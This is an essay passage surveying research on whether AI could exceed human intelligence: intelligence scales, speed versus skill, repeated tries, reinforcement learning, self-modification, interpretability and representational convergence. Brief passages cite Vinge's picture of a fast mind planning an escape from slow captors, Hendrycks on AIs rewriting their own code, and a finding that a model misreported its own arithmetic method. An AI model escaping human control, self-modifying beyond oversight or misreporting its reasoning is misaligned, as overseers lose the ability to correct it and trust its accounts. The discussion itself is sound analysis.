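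Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which any two problem-solving methods do equally well when every possible problem counts the same. A beetle would then tie with a person, so ranking them requires deciding which problems matter more.

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the formula might rule out the beetle comparison. No agent can score more than 1, because the rewards never exceed 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. If a beetle scored 0.1 and a person 0.6, a machine would need 1.1 to be as far above the person as the person is above the beetle. A person score of only 0.01 would leave plenty of room for such a machine, and nobody knows which score is closer to the truth.

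### Many abilities and no agreed weights

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a single scale. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He knows of no evidence for ranking even a few animals, such as an octopus, a cat, a parrot and a gorilla, by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but few of its other mental abilities would impress us.

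Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. A mind's total score depends on how one lists the types of task and weights them, and a different list with different weights would be about as reasonable and might give a very different answer. Suppose a machine scores 95 out of 100 at proving theorems and 30 at running a busy kitchen, while a person scores 40 and 90. With equal weights, the person wins 65 to 62.5. If theorems count for 60% of the total, the machine wins 69 to 60.

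A single number works tolerably well for people because someone who does well on one part of an intelligence test usually does well on the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to expect the same pattern in a machine, and they warn against inferring broad ability from a high IQ score or general stupidity from one bizarre mistake. People also make strange mistakes, such as falling for optical illusions, without being generally stupid.

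Human ability is also less general than it seems to us. Yampolskiy relays an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its million fibres in a random order, the child would never learn to see properly, although the same information would reach the brain. A computer program with no built-in assumptions about which points in an image are neighbours would learn equally well whether or not the points were scrambled. People are also good at finding a short route through a scatter of points but worse at finding the longest one than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

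Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a mind learns new skills, which depends on what it started with as well as what it can do in the end. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. The program learned far more per day, but the professional learned far more per game. Ord lists data, computing power and built-in knowledge among the inputs that such a measure could count, and each could produce a different ranking. Chollet's proposal is a useful correction to test scores, but it still requires choosing how much weight to give each input.

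AI systems in 2026 are still uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call them "strange intelligence" because they combine superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share. The two authors mention trouble with everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity but offer no test results. Anthropic's tests show the same unevenness within AI research. Its models far outdid skilled people at speeding up a small training program but rarely improved on a researcher's good choice of direction. One reason, Ord suggests, is that much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists.

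### Ahead on every ability that matters

One mind can still be better than another at everything anyone cares about, and every choice of weights then ranks that mind higher. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, doesn't need a single scale. The animals on Kelly's list are hard to rank because none of them is ahead in everything, but that doesn't mean no two minds can be ranked.

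People don't outperform beetles at everything. A dung beetle can roll its ball in a straight line at night by the light of the Milky Way, which no person could do with a beetle's eyes and brain. We call people more intelligent because we give little weight to such skills, and because people can build instruments that do the same job. The phrase "domains of interest" implicitly excludes the beetle's specialities. A machine might likewise be worse than people at some things but better at everything that affects the outcome of a war or a research programme.

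Kelly replies that no machine will outdo people at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general tool is worse at each job than a specialised one. That is a reasonable rule for physical tools such as penknives, but software can avoid the trade-off more easily, since one program can contain many specialised ones and use whichever suits the problem. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that an agent combining the best AI programs of the time would already outperform any individual person on average. That average still depends on how each ability is weighted, and he didn't build the agent, but he shows why specialisation need not be a barrier.

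The current unevenness might also be temporary. Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI progress to a flood rising over a landscape. Arithmetic was in the lowlands and went under first, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. On that picture, machines look uneven until they match people in every skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to fall short of people in some skills for as long as machines and brains have different designs. Both views fit the record so far, in which machines have passed people in one skill after another at widely different dates.

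An intelligence explosion may not require machines to match humans at every ability. In Goertzel's summary, the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that it does not matter if "intelligence" is a confused bundle of abilities, as long as technology can keep improving some of the key ones. For Good's argument, the key abilities are those needed for AI research, so a machine could design its successor even if it was very bad at kitchen work.

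Machines could surpass us on any weighting of abilities by being better at every one, but that wouldn't show that they surpass us by as much as we surpass beetles. Someone who is slightly better than her brother at everything is ahead of him on any weighting, and so is a mind that can solve whole classes of problems he could never solve. To tell those two cases apart, we have to ask what the better mind can do that the other can't, and whether the other could do it with more time.

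## Whether thinking faster can replace thinking better

In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge divided minds beyond ours into two kinds. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster, like Bostrom's speed superintelligence. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed, though Vinge found it hard to say what. To show that the distinction matters, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

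At a million times normal speed, the dog would live its thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge clearly expects those years to produce no human insight, but he gives no argument for this intuition, and the dog also lacks language, books and a teacher. He also doubts that human minds could cope with such long periods. He thinks a mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and that a weakly superhuman one would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, that mind would experience three weeks as about 57,000 years.

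A weakly superhuman mind could still do a great deal before it burned out. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked up at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend a year planning an escape while about half a minute passed for the captors, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would get out. The plan could work even if the captors were able to understand every idea in it, because they wouldn't have time to think of it first.

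### Speeding up the thinker or the world

The effect of extra speed depends on what else speeds up. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines simulated people living in a simulated world. If a faster computer speeds up the people and their world together, they notice no change unless they can see the real world, which seems to slow down. They make the same decisions as before, but sooner in our time.

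If only the world speeds up, the people in it get more information for each decision but less time to think about it. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues who suddenly start answering quickly. If only the people speed up, they can think longer about what they observe, but they don't observe any more than before. Hutter expects this to improve their decisions, though perhaps only up to a point, because there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

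A mathematician needs few new observations, so might benefit from centuries of extra thought. A doctor with one ambiguous blood test can't work out what a second test would show just by thinking longer. AI research is somewhere in between. If the researchers are themselves AIs, a faster computer speeds up both them and their software experiments, which is closer to Hutter's first case. They would make discoveries sooner by our calendar, but no more of them per year of their own time.

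Some tasks have a ceiling on performance. Nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, however long they think. Hutter argues that if intelligence in general has such a ceiling, minds that reach it can differ only in speed and information. If people were not far below the ceiling, they could record what those minds did and follow it in slow motion. He doubts that we are that close but can't rule it out.

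Hutter points out that speed is not what separates people from dogs, or dogs from worms. Whether enough speed could close gaps like these is less clear.

### When more tries are enough

The simplest use of extra speed is to try more often. Suppose a mind has a probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and no try affects the next. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of succeeding at least once is

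1 − (1 − p)^k

If a mind has a one-in-a-million chance of success on each try, it has a 63% chance of succeeding within a million tries and a more than 99% chance within five million. If its chance on each try is 10^-30, even a thousand trillion tries give it only about one chance in a thousand trillion of success. It would need about 10^30 tries to reach 63%, which would take about two million times the age of the universe at a million tries a second. A mind a million times faster would still need more than twice the age of the universe.

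Both minds could solve the problem in principle, and their chances of doing so differ only in degree. But no feasible amount of time makes up for the difference, so the mind with the lower chance can't solve the problem in practice.

Fairly ordinary differences in skill can produce very large differences in the chance of solving a long problem. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps, and the solver finds out only at the end whether it worked. Someone who gets each step right one time in ten has a 10^-30 chance of getting them all right. Someone who gets each step right half the time has a chance of about one in a billion, and would need about 18 minutes on average at a million tries a second. On a two-step problem, the same two people would succeed one time in a hundred and one time in four, which wouldn't suggest that one of them had abilities the other could never match.

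If the weaker solver can check each step before going on to the next, it needs only about ten tries per step, or 300 in all. Speed is therefore a good substitute for skill when a mind can recognise partial progress, and a very poor one otherwise. The solver also has to recognise the final answer. Someone with a proof checker can find the one correct proof among a million guesses, but there is no similar test for finding one good business plan among a million.

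Real tries are rarely independent. A thinker who remembers past failures can avoid repeating them, which makes extra time more useful than the formula implies. But if every try starts from the same false assumption, p may be exactly zero, and extra time won't help.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the formula for language models and confirm it on maths problems. On any one problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over many problems, that chance shrinks much more slowly, because a few very hard problems stay unsolved long after the rest are solved.

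For example, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after k tries is 1/(k + 1). Reducing it to 1% takes 99 tries, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 999. For a single problem with a p of one half, seven tries are enough to reach 1% and ten to reach 0.1%. A model's average score can therefore keep rising slowly with more tries while some of the problems remain hopeless.

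### Trading training for thinking time

AI developers can spend computing power on training a system or on letting it think for longer when someone uses it, and they can measure how well one replaces the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reported an early measurement using Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much searching ahead during play to play equally well.

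Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of their games. The odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. Jones thought that playing Hex might therefore amount to picking the best from a pool of strategies, and that more computing power makes the pool larger, although he accepted that the match could be a coincidence. If he is right, much of what looks like better play comes from more tries.

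Hex is close to an ideal case for replacing training with thinking time. A program can simulate every move exactly, and the rules determine who has won. But Jones found that extra search eventually stopped helping any given program. He tested only searches of 1 to 512 positions, so the trade-off he measured between training and search doesn't show whether a poorly trained program could catch up by searching a billion times as many positions.

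The language models now used for difficult problems write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can let such a model think for longer by having it write more or start again several times. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a small model that uses this time well can outperform a larger one on hard reasoning problems, but the gain depends on the task and on how the model searches for and checks its answers. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra tries help more than extra training when the task is easy enough and the method for picking the best answer is reliable. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

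Thinking for longer can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports diminishing returns from longer chains of thought, in which models sometimes abandon correct answers. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared ways of using 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Splitting them among several separate chains of thought gave about 22% and 47% more accuracy than two methods of prolonging a single chain.

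Other problems favour one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) showed that one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones on questions about whether points in a network are connected. Someone who walks only the first mile of a road, however many times, will never learn where it leads after fifty. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested tasks with many steps to carry out. Taking a majority vote among many short answers helped a little, but less than using a larger model or giving the same model a chain of thought.

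These results are consistent if short attempts work best when the solution is short and the main danger is getting stuck in a mistake, while long chains work best when each step depends on the result of the one before. A faster mind could use its extra time either way, but it would benefit from a long chain only if it were reliable enough to reach the end.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured reliability in five models from the same family. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. In one task, they had to add up lists of between 2 and 500 whole numbers. Each model's chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the list grew, but much more slowly in the larger models. With twice as many parameters, a model could typically handle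 a list about 1.6 times as long.

For the smallest model, the chance of success fell by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 26 additional numbers in the list. For the largest, the same fall took about 364 numbers. If success kept falling at these rates, the largest model would add up a list of 400 numbers correctly about one time in three, and the smallest about one time in four million. This is an extrapolation, because Laber and colleagues gave each model only 100 lists of each length, and their curves allow success to level off above zero. But it shows how the 30-step example could arise in real systems when both models can add but the smaller one makes more mistakes.

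The larger models did not need noticeably fewer tokens to reach a correct answer, so their advantage didn't come from a shorter method. The problem also doesn't require a more intelligent mind, since a pocket calculator would beat all five models. Letting the smallest model use one would help it far more than giving it four million tries.

### Whether practice adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model new abilities or makes its old ones more reliable, and they also use repeated tries to investigate this. During training, the model tries each problem several times, a program marks the final answers, and the kinds of attempt that succeed become more likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so this is one of the nearest things in current AI to a mind improving by its own practice. Good's argument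 depends on such improvement taking a mind beyond what it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries.

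Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that a base model could solve. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, so the base models weren't just guessing. They also tested a model trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate a stronger model. It solved more problems than its base model however many tries both had, so the comparison can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

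Two later studies support the first part of that conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school maths problems that a model got right only after brief training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their base models on physics and maths. Most of the gains came from finishing before a length limit or from being right more often on problems the base model could already solve.

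Yang counted a problem as potentially new if the base model finished all eight tries and got every one wrong. Such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores, after subtracting the reverse cases. Eight tries are too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight 43% of the time. But this should make new abilities look more common than they are, which strengthens Yang's finding that they are rare. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up as real differences.

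The second part of the conclusion, that training narrows what a model can solve, is easier to misread. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the repeated-tries formula to explain why scores at 256 tries fall. In typical training, a model gets eight tries at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success on each try is probably around 1/8, so 256 tries are almost certain to include a success. More practice on that problem can't noticeably raise the score at 256 tries, but it can make the model favour a few approaches and lose others that it needs for other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, first-try success rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

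A fall in the total number of problems solved can hide some gains. Chen and colleagues found that during training, a model learned to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but could no longer solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight tries, the model solved more problems than its base on difficult tests, with 256 tries at each problem. This is good evidence against treating the base model's range as a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't show that the gained problems were once impossible, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try will fail all 256 tries 77% of the time.

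Mingjie Liu and colleagues had already disputed the idea of a ceiling in *ProRL* (2025), reporting that much longer training extends what a model can solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trace the evidence for this claim to two-dimensional letter puzzles on which the base model did poorly. Yang's 20 models include a later version, ProRL v2, which improved on physics only because it finished within its length limit more often. This is evidence against a general extension of its abilities, but results on physics problems can't show what the original model learned about letter puzzles.

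Varied training data makes it hard to tell where a new strategy came from, so Sun and colleagues designed a cleaner test. They took a video game about building factories that sort robots, wrote a new programming language for it, and made up puzzles that no model could have seen. A model with four billion parameters tried each puzzle in one family 128 times and solved none of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because it works by reinforcing successful tries and there were none.

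They then gave the model partial credit for each test case its program passed. It still completed fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but that was enough for them to switch back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps almost nothing happened. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles in that family. Going from 0 in 128 to a perfect score is far more than a modest gain in reliability. It also fits the 30-step example, in which a hopeless search becomes manageable once the solver can recognise partial progress. Here, though, the researchers had to make partial progress recognisable by writing test cases that gave useful partial scores.

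A skill that appears in this way might already have been present in the base model at a very low probability. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, addressed this by training a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. It learned rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the harder strings if it applied one rule at a time. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 tries.

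The trained model had learned to combine rules into shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step, although its original training contained no such shortcuts. They appeared reliably only when that training had included long runs of reductions. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from components the base model supplies.

They then repeated the experiment on simplifying logical circuits, using an existing language model with four billion parameters. The model learned shortcuts again, and applied one correctly in seven of nine cases although training had never required it.

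This is probably the best evidence that practice can build a new skill, but the base model failed partly because the slow way of solving the problem didn't fit within the length limit. With more room, it might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time, and the trained model's advantage would then be that it thinks more compactly. Extra room might not have been enough, however, since the base model solved only 10 of the 16 problems at the easiest level in 1,024 tries.

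Evidence from more open-ended tasks is weaker. In one category of tasks for AI agents, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite of Yue's pattern. The trained model was slightly behind its base model on the first try and four percentage points ahead at 64 tries. The paper concludes that the base model couldn't solve the extra problems with any number of tries, but results from 64 tries can't establish that.

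Trained models still struggle with problems that require an unfamiliar approach. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on maths problems where the methods practised in training no longer worked, and their success rate was often still 0% after reinforcement learning. It improved clearly in only one setting, where the model was using its old methods on easy cases in which they happened to work. Sun and colleagues also found that their models coped with harder versions and combinations of familiar tasks but did badly when a task needed a different kind of solution.

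*Select and Improve* (2026) tested this more directly by teaching some models only to reason forwards from the start of a problem and others only to reason backwards from the result. Reinforcement learning helped them solve longer problems with the method they had been taught, but they did not discover the other one. Models that had seen both methods learned to choose between them. These were small models trained for a limited time, and a larger one might have found the missing method. But it would first have had to produce that method by chance, and a method with a probability of 10^-30 will almost never come up, either during training or afterwards.

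## How the structure of machine thinking could differ

A mind rarely learns a method through practice unless it first tries that method by chance, but someone who can edit the mind directly can add the method themselves. Speed alone doesn't change a mind's methods, but copying, editing, shared learning and a larger working memory, all of which Bostrom lists as digital advantages, could change how it approaches problems.

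### Copying, sharing and editing

Each human specialist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas AI companies already run thousands of copies of a single trained model. A copy made halfway through a problem contains all the work so far, so ten copies could each try a different next step from the same point, which no human team can do. Language models can already do this, because a copy needs only the same parameters and the same text. But human groups gain from having members with different knowledge and approaches, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, while copies of a model all share any blind spots it has.

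Copies sharing what they learn would make a larger difference. If one copy spent a month mastering a hospital's records system, every other copy could then know the system within a day. In 2026, this is only partly possible. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that a conversation does not change Claude's long-term connections. Whatever a copy works out is lost unless someone saves the text. Copies can leave each other notes, roughly as people do with textbooks, and a company can train its next model on records of the copies' work. Both methods are less direct than merging two copies' experience.

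Self-editing matters most for an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagined AIs copying their own code and changing any part of it, perhaps thousands of times an hour. Existing systems can do some of this. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe systems that alter their own prompts, stored memories and skills, weights, or the code around the model. The gains usually level off, often within a few rounds when a system relies only on its own judgement.

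The mathematician John von Neumann thought that a machine below some threshold of complexity could build only simpler machines, while one above it could build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-improving AI crosses an equivalent threshold when it has a sufficiently complete description of its own workings. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can obtain its own full code and run or change it, even though a complete description would seem to need a description of itself, and so on for ever. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a self-improving program on paper. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given change is an improvement, and they find no evidence that current models have complete access to themselves.

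That condition may be stricter than necessary. A second copy could read the first copy's weights as a file, and companies have improved their models for years without a complete description of any of them. Understanding the weights is harder, because the file contains billions of numbers and what each one is for isn't clear from reading it. Researchers have come closest to a full explanation in very small networks.

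### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network with the same general design as a language model to do addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 wraps around to 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in its input showed that 8 comes after 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and had to work out the answers for the rest.

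By studying the finished network's weights and activity, Nanda and colleagues found that it turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. If k is 1, the number 100 sits 100/113 of the way round a circle. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. To add b, it rotates the point by a further angle wb, using two identities from school trigonometry:

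cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score 0.998, which would be hard to tell apart. The network adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

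Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its answers clearly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its already tiny error by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise.

A one-layer network trained to add numbers modulo 113 used trigonometry, which nobody had taught it. Hardly anyone would add 100 and 50 this way, so the method is clearly different in structure, but it doesn't let the network solve anything that a person couldn't solve by subtracting 113 from 150. People can also understand the method, which fits into a few lines of school mathematics. An alien method can turn out to be familiar once someone has found it. But finding this one took a lot of manual work on a small network with a single job, and a large model has many layers and a great many jobs.

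### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Judging by its answers, the network suddenly learned to add. It first memorised the pairs it had trained on and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

When Nanda and colleagues looked only at the five key frequencies, they saw the rotation method form gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network's answers to new pairs stayed poor. The training also favoured small weights, and this pressure then removed the memorised answers, which the network no longer needed. Its answers to new pairs improved suddenly during this removal.

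A similar dispute concerns much larger networks. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models' scores on many tests stay low as the models grow and then jump. Nanda and colleagues note that the same report showed the models' error at predicting text falling smoothly with size. If abilities do arrive in jumps, a somewhat larger model could have abilities its developer did not expect. Such jumps would fit Yudkowsky's view of AI progress better than Christiano's.

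Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the sudden jumps in ability as language models grow come from how tests are scored. Tests often give a mark only for a perfect answer. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, scores rose smoothly with model size.

A model's score can seem to jump suddenly even when its skill at each step grows steadily. If a 30-step problem earns a mark only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about one problem in 800. At 90% it solves 4%, at 95% it solves 21%, and at 99% it solves 74%.

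Schaeffer's argument is a good reason not to infer a sudden change inside a model from a sudden change in its score. It is less reassuring about the consequences, because people often need the whole problem solved. For example, an AI that gets only 29 of the 30 steps right in designing its successor would still fail at the task.

The scoring method can't explain every jump, either. Nanda's network improved abruptly on new pairs even by a measure that gives partial credit for leaning towards the right answer. This jump happened as a single network trained, whereas Wei compared networks of different sizes, so it doesn't settle the original dispute. It does show that a network can improve suddenly by one measure and gradually by another.

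No one yet knows how to tell in advance which measure to watch. Nanda and colleagues found theirs only after working out the method the trained network used, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

### How a language model adds and rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and followed how one feature affects another. They then checked the results by strengthening or suppressing those features in the real model.

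Given 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way in the text the model learned from, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method.

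The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 also appears in text that contains no explicit addition problem. In one citation, it helped the model predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The model also plans ahead when it writes verse, even though it produces one word at a time. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line leading to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, the researchers chose a rhyme word and inserted it at that point, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

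None of this looks very alien. People estimate, remember that 6 and 9 make 15, and think of rhymes in advance, although they don't usually add by combining an estimate with a last digit. People also misreport their own thinking. In choice-blindness experiments, which Dehaene and Naccache mention, people readily give reasons for choices they never made. But Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those pictures covered a small part of what the model was doing. The methods researchers can read may be the most human-like ones.

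### Reasoning without words

Language models often write out their reasoning, but they can also do some of it silently. Anthropic researchers studied silent reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely, on average across a thousand texts, to produce that word now or later. Together, these patterns make up what they call the J-space.

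In one experiment, researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence correctly while the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers.

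Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that one such pattern can serve many purposes. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Other processes do not depend on the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, it called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

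When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space patterns throughout, the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its success at silent multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. It did much better on maths problems when it wrote the steps down. Silent reasoning therefore seems to have a limit that writing helps overcome, much as paper helps a person with long division. One reason, Dehaene and Naccache point out, is that the human brain can keep a thought going in loops, while the model passes each word through a fixed series of layers and can build on the result only by producing more words.

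This reasoning is silent but not entirely wordless, because the researchers looked for patterns tied to words. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and most of the rest appears to be routine work such as grammar. But the researchers accept that their method misses some of what the model reasons with, including many ideas that no single word expresses. If a machine did have a concept people lack, it would probably be among the hardest for this method to find.

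### Working memory and context windows

Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items, slightly fewer than Bostrom does. A language model's context window, the text it can take into account when producing the next word, can be much larger. By 2024, Google offered a model with a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Comparing those numbers directly would give the machine an advantage of more than a hundred thousand to one.

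A context window is less like working memory than like a book that the reader can open instantly at any page. Dehaene and Naccache note that earlier text is equally available to the model however far back it is. This is an advantage over a person, who might not connect a remark on page 40 with a contradiction on page 900. Working memory is the small amount of information that a mind is actively combining at one moment, and the J-space is a closer equivalent to that.

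Anthropic's researchers found about 25 J-space patterns active at a time, but many were near-duplicates. After reading "shark", the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" active. To count separate ideas, they gave the model lists of 80 unrelated words. At any point, only about six of the words it had read were active, and only one or two in any single layer. Earlier words dropped out as new ones arrived. The model could hold two simple ideas at once, but it had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while holding something else.

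The experiment gives no sign that Sonnet 4.5 has a vastly larger working memory than a person. However, six words in a network are not exactly the same kind of thing as four items in a brain, and the method may miss some of what the model holds. The model can also look back at a word that has dropped out of its working memory, as a person can look back at a shopping list.

A machine with a much larger working memory might solve problems differently. A person has to keep four things in mind to see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, and four things form six possible pairs. Forty things form 780 pairs. A mind that could hold all forty might immediately notice a pattern that people would need weeks to work out on paper, or might never think to look for. This change would be the most similar to the one Penn and colleagues see between apes and people, but a longer context window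 doesn't provide it by itself.

### Whether different networks come to think alike

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If it is true of powerful minds in general, a superintelligence might represent the world much as existing networks do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, and extends it to the human brain, but says researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging towards.

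To test the idea, researchers can show photographs to one network and their captions to another. Each network represents each item as a point in its own internal space. The researchers can compare the two arrangements as a whole, or check only whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both. A beagle might be close to other dogs in both spaces even if the distance from dogs to cars is quite different.

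*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons larger networks can look more alike by chance. Common measures of overall similarity rise with the number of dimensions in a network's internal space, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 20-layer networks have 400 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so deeper networks have more opportunities to match by chance.

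Gröger and colleagues shuffled which photograph went with which caption to measure how much similarity arose by chance, then corrected for it. The trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. The overlap in nearest neighbours remained, even between pictures and text, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Neighbour overlap was harder to inflate because two networks' lists of ten neighbours among 1,000 items would share only about 1% of them by chance.

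The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a best match over many layers can remove the overall trend, so its disappearance doesn't prove that there was none. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures Gröger's team compared differ in more than scale. Some are based on which items are related and others on exact distances, which may partly explain the contrast between "local" and "overall" similarity. Agreement about neighbours is fairly secure for now, but whether the similarity goes beyond that is unresolved.

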